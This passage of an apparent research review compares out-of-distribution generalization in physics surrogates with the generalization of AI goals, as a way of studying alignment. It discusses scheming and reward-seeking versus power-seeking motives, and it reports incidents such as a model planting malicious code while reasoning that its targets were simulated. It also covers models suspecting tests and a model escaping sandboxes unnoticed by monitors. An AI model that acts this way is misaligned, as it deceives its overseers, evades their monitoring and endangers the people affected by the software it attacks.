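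This makes goals more like physics, because each requirement has a measurable result. But the guarantees apply only to requirements drawn from the same distribution as those used for evaluation. A situation that nobody thought to write a requirement for still falls outside that distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

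An approximate goal may also not be good enough. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that networks can extrapolate indefinitely far if they represent a mechanism exactly, and otherwise fail. It adds that people built most of the exactness into current systems, and that built-in structure can't go beyond what its designer anticipated. This agrees with the evidence on surrogates, where a built-in symmetry guaranteed only that symmetry. If the argument applied to goals, it would be discouraging, because nobody can write human values down exactly.

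In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a safe AI system may not need exactly right values. A system that optimised the whole future would need them, but one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue only needs to behave safely in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make on specially designed pictures but can still be reliable enough for practical use. AI weather models are also useful approximations, since they forecast well over several days without reproducing the finest detail.

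Carlsmith is undecided about whether generalization will be favourable. Current models behave well in many situations somewhat outside their training, and Carlsmith argues that anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too. But Carlsmith also thinks it is too early to take much comfort from this, and that relying on strange motivations in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. The cyclone experiment also supports caution, because tests on ordinary weather didn't reveal what its models lacked.

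### Frequencies and concepts

Spectral bias concerns frequencies, and a frequency needs a coordinate, such as position along a rod, but honesty has no obvious coordinate. This kind of inductive bias also operates at a much lower level than behavior like scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. No one knows how to use a kernel's eigenvalues to calculate the chance that a model schemes.

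One answer is that spectral bias is a special case of a more general tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues collect results that show this tendency. Deep networks without nonlinear activations first learn the patterns that account for most of the relation between inputs and outputs. Small language models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, then more complex structures. If this holds for dispositions too, a trait that appears in much of the training data should be easier to learn than one that depends on rare distinctions. This is plausible but much less precise than the 1/k² rule for sine waves.

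The research on language models suggests that a higher-level theory would have to predict when a disposition is hard to dislodge, how the model's starting state affects what it learns, and when training produces a general disposition instead of a narrow one. The theory would have to be consistent with what researchers know about simpler networks, but they probably couldn't derive it from that knowledge alone.

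Language models learn many relevant concepts before alignment training, which is another reason to doubt that findings about surrogates transfer directly to goals. A surrogate usually starts from random weights and has to learn the relevant quantities from scratch, which Vafa and colleagues' transformer failed to do with gravity. Carlsmith points out that a language model, because it is trained on a vast amount of human writing, already has some version of concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping its behavior. This makes those concepts more likely to structure its motivations. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have given humans a direct desire for genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee being motivated by it, but already having the concept should make the intended goal easier to learn. In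 this respect, the failures of small surrogates may make the prospects for goals look worse than they are.

The idea of distance from the training data still roughly applies when inputs differ in concepts rather than frequencies. Emergent misalignment weakened as questions became less like the training data, much as an FNO's error grew with distance from the training boundary values. But adding a few random tokens to a question could also swing a model's answers from harmless to evil, so we can't count on a language model to show the smooth change that Shikhman found on the plate.

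### Models that can reason about their situation

When a researcher tests a surrogate on a storm, the result also applies to the same storm in use, because the network computes the same output from the same input. A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and take them into account. Hunter and colleagues note that a deceptively misaligned model could exploit the shift from training to deployment by behaving well only under observation. The inputs in the two situations would then differ in the signs that determine how the model behaves.

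The change from being checked to not being checked is formally another distribution shift. But developers can't safely collect examples of how a model behaves when no one is checking. They can't, for example, give it a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it takes it. Artificial opportunities are useful only if the model can't distinguish them from real ones, and training against bad behaviour in them might teach the model to spot the difference. *Broadening the training set for alignment* warns that training on such scenarios could also backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

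*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the resulting task as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, not only in situations that people can check. How a surrogate makes its predictions also matters. A weather model that had learned only the usual speed of cold fronts would predict a slow one badly, though it would make that mistake whether or not anyone was checking.

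Reasoning can also improve generalization. A surrogate doesn't check whether a new plate is outside its training data, whereas a language model can recognise that a situation is unusual, think about why a rule exists and consult a person. The examples that most improved Claude's behaviour in test dilemmas included reasoning about ethics. But reasoning also makes good test results weaker evidence than they are in physics, because the model's behaviour may depend on what it believes about the test.

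The table rates how well each physics finding supports the corresponding claim about goals.

| Physics finding | Counterpart for goals | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Many rules fit the same training data | Many goals fit the same rewarded behaviour | Strong, because the argument applies to any learner |
| Accuracy inside the training range doesn't rank models by robustness | Good conduct in familiar tests doesn't rank models by safety elsewhere | Strong as a warning, with direct examples in language models |
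| The learner's bias determines predictions beyond the data | Design, training method and earlier training influence which disposition a model learns | Strong on whether bias matters, weak on which disposition results |
| Varied data help if they cover the dimension that shifts | Varied alignment training helps if it covers the relevant situations | Moderate, because nobody can list those situations and variety may favour reward-seeking |
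| Networks learn low frequencies first | Models learn simpler dispositions first | Weak, without an agreed measure of how simple a disposition is |
| Checking against the equation corrects a surrogate in a new case | Outside feedback corrects a goal in a new situation | Weak, except where a reliable check exists, as for proofs |
| Errors outside the range reach a measured size | Goals go wrong at a similar rate | None, because loss of accuracy and pursuit of a wrong goal are different quantities |
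| A test result holds for the same input in use | Good conduct in a test continues in a real situation of the same kind | Weak if the model can tell the two apart |

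## How can a model's conduct in new situations be anticipated?

No equation predicts how a language model will behave in a new situation, so forecasts have to come from experiments, reasoning about how the model was trained, or statistics on its past behaviour. All three assume that something stays the same between the known cases and the new one, and they fail when it doesn't.

### Withholding the costly cases

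The cyclone experiment, which deleted the strongest storms from a weather model's training data, suggests a way to test dispositions. Suppose developers want a model to admit its mistakes. They might train it on mild cases, such as a wrong date in a draft email, and hope that it will also own up after deleting a customer's records, when an admission would end its task. To test that hope, they could train copies of one model on different sets of examples and give them all the same costly mistakes:

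| Training examples | What the copy helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Mild and costly mistakes | The best result this kind of training can achieve |
| Mild mistakes only | Whether the disposition extends to higher costs |
| A random sample of the first set, as large as the second | Whether any loss comes merely from having less data |
| Mild mistakes in all fields, costly ones only in programming | Whether costly cases in one field help in another, such as bookkeeping |

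If the second copy admits mistakes as often as the first when the consequences of admitting them are serious, the disposition extends at least that far. If it admits them less often once the consequences are worse than any in its training, it has probably learned something closer to "admit mistakes when the consequences are minor", which fits the mild examples equally well.

The task and the error must stay the same at every level, with only the stated consequences changing. Mistakes with serious consequences tend to happen in long tasks with tools, and Kutasov and colleagues found that models' good conduct depends partly on such features. The developers also need to check that the model can find the error when someone asks it to review the work, because otherwise it might be silent only because it can't find the error.

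Pretraining is harder to control, because a language model's pretraining data contains many stories of people confessing to expensive mistakes. Removing such cases from the fine-tuning data therefore shows only what fine-tuning contributes.

In a related experiment on scheming, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models in a fairly narrow set of situations not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user, then tested them in a wider set. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Claude's training on ethical advice was also narrow, yet it improved Claude's conduct as an agent. Such tests are limited to withheld cases that researchers can stage, however, and predicting conduct in a real case with higher stakes than any staged one is still extrapolation.

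### Reasoning from what training rewards

The behavioral selection model starts from the training process. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to work out which motivations would lead a model to act in ways that strengthen those same motivations.

Its main example is a coding agent rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. Arrows run from the agent's motivation to the code it writes, from the code to the tests passed and the reward model's score, and from both of these to the reward. Because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the reward, another arrow runs from the reward to the motivation's influence on the model after release. A final arrow runs from that influence to effects in the world.

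Suppose one of ten tests is faulty, so that correct code fails it, and the reward model gives 4 points for good code and a fifth for flattering comments. Four motivations would then do as follows:

| Motivation | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers want | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Pass the tests | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Earn reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Gain lasting power | 10 | 5 | 15 |

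The power-seeker scores well because high reward is how it gains influence after release. A patchwork of narrow motivations, such as passing tests on some tasks and flattering graders on others, could also score 15. The intended motivation is at a disadvantage because the grading is flawed, but the graph doesn't show which of the three top scorers training will produce. All three behave identically in training but could behave very differently afterwards.

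Developers can distinguish some of a model's possible motives by openly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward should accept, but one that seeks power might refuse because accepting could prevent its release. Relying on this test alone could therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave the power-seekers, which are more dangerous.

When several motivations score equally well, the model's prediction depends on the network's prior leanings, which favour different motivations. Many long-term goals would lead an AI system to seek power, which makes power-seeking more likely. But seeking reward directly takes less reasoning, which favours reward-seekers. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these considerations.

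Real training also stops well short of the highest possible reward. For example, an agent penalised early for a crude trick may never discover a subtle version that would be rewarded. When the order of events matters this much, a graph of a single training task isn't very informative. Future AI systems might also shape their successors so deliberately that selection by reward explains little. For now the model is most useful for deciding which motivations to test for, and it doesn't give their probabilities.

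### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

A model that misbehaves once in a million conversations will probably pass a test of a thousand, but then misbehave many times a day in wide use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks before anyone has seen the behaviour.

A model's answers vary when it receives the same query repeatedly, so every query has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if a single attempt looks harmless. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the worst of n queries. Their extrapolation formula can be written as

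−log p(n) = C · n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the positive constants C and k by taking logarithms twice and fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. It assumes that, on this double-logarithmic scale, the share of queries above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises.

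For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Worst query's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
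| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Many low probabilities can also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

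They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions, under many different system prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%. Those are the questions where a developer would most need a forecast.

All these results depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to up to a thousand times as many queries, but not to new kinds of query. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users put it to new uses. The method is like estimating the strongest storm in a longer record of the same climate, which would not show how strong storms would be in a warmer one.

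The method also needs good estimates of very small probabilities, which can require many samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers. Importance sampling then corrects for the steering by giving less weight to answers the original model would rarely produce. The queries still have to be representative.

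### Replaying real conversations

Representative queries can be taken from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates.

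When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the cases where the two methods could be compared, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The rates predicted from the replays were typically off by a factor of about 1.75.

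For GPT-5.4, the replays were not clearly more accurate than the simplest forecast, which was that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. They were also more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but this comparison favours them, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed. Scoring weather models only on record-breaking days similarly favours models that exaggerate.

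The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked caused less error than flaws in the simulation.

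These forecasts covered successive models from one family that were used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence about a model with substantially new tools or capabilities. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would also probably not appear in a million replayed conversations.

### Widening the training range

Developers can also train the model on a wider range of situations, so that it has to extrapolate less. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that recognises forks. If the network trains on forks with three to five tines, a six-tined fork differs from its training data in only one respect, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table differs in several. The post roughly likens the second case to training a chatbot and hoping that it could run the world.

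The post therefore recommends adding difficult decisions to the training data, such as whether the model should copy its weights to another computer when a user argues persuasively that doing so would prevent a disaster. It also recommends varying irrelevant details, such as the length and setting of the conversation. The post reports no experiment of its own. The 2% of levels with a moved coin and the unused tools in Claude's training data both suggest that such variety can help, but neither involved a decision this important.

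Such training could backfire, according to the post. For example, developers might train a system mainly to seek power and reason well, then add some final training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant. Because it reasons well, the system might notice that this conclusion conflicts with its power-seeking and decide that the conclusion was a mistake.

Broader training also leaves fewer situations for testing. The experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail tests shows that developers have to keep some kinds of situation out of the training data if they want to measure generalization.

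### Asking for help

An agent that can't avoid unfamiliar situations might still detect them and hand over control. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In 1,000 test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent could ask a mentor to choose its next move. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels like those in the test.

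The researchers first had the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. With each of the five uncertainty measures they tried, the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Detectors of unusual images, or of unusual activity inside the agent's network, worked somewhat better.

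Asking the mentor for help at random moments worked about as well as these detectors and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests probably did well because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin. The benefit therefore came from the mentor's skill, and the agent's own signals added little or nothing.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first received the game image, and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It asked more often when no coin was visible (13.4%) than when one was (6.1%), mainly near ledges, where coins often lay. Both did far better than asking at random.

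Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably leaves out the coin. Their evidence is indirect, because a controller that scores well by relying on ledges could ignore a faint coin signal even if the representation contained one. If they are right, no measure of the agent's uncertainty could detect that the coin had moved. A user of a physics surrogate can measure, without using the network, how much of an input lies at frequencies absent from training. A similar check for the coin would require knowing beforehand that coins matter.

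### Models that suspect a test

Every forecast based on tests also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test cases, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of cases like these. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper limit for such cases is about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

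A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

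A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its conduct better or worse. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common, so suspicion, rather than training, may explain part of the improvement they reported. Suspicion can also give a model an excuse for bad conduct. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

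Newer models behaved better in this scenario, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they suspected they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results but different behavior in deployment.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests. It labeled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and its rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5.4% than to 98.9%. But replays mostly reproduce ordinary use and rarely give a model a chance to do serious harm, so developers still have to stage such chances.

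Developers can also monitor models after release and rely less on forecasts. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to escape the weakest sandbox succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.
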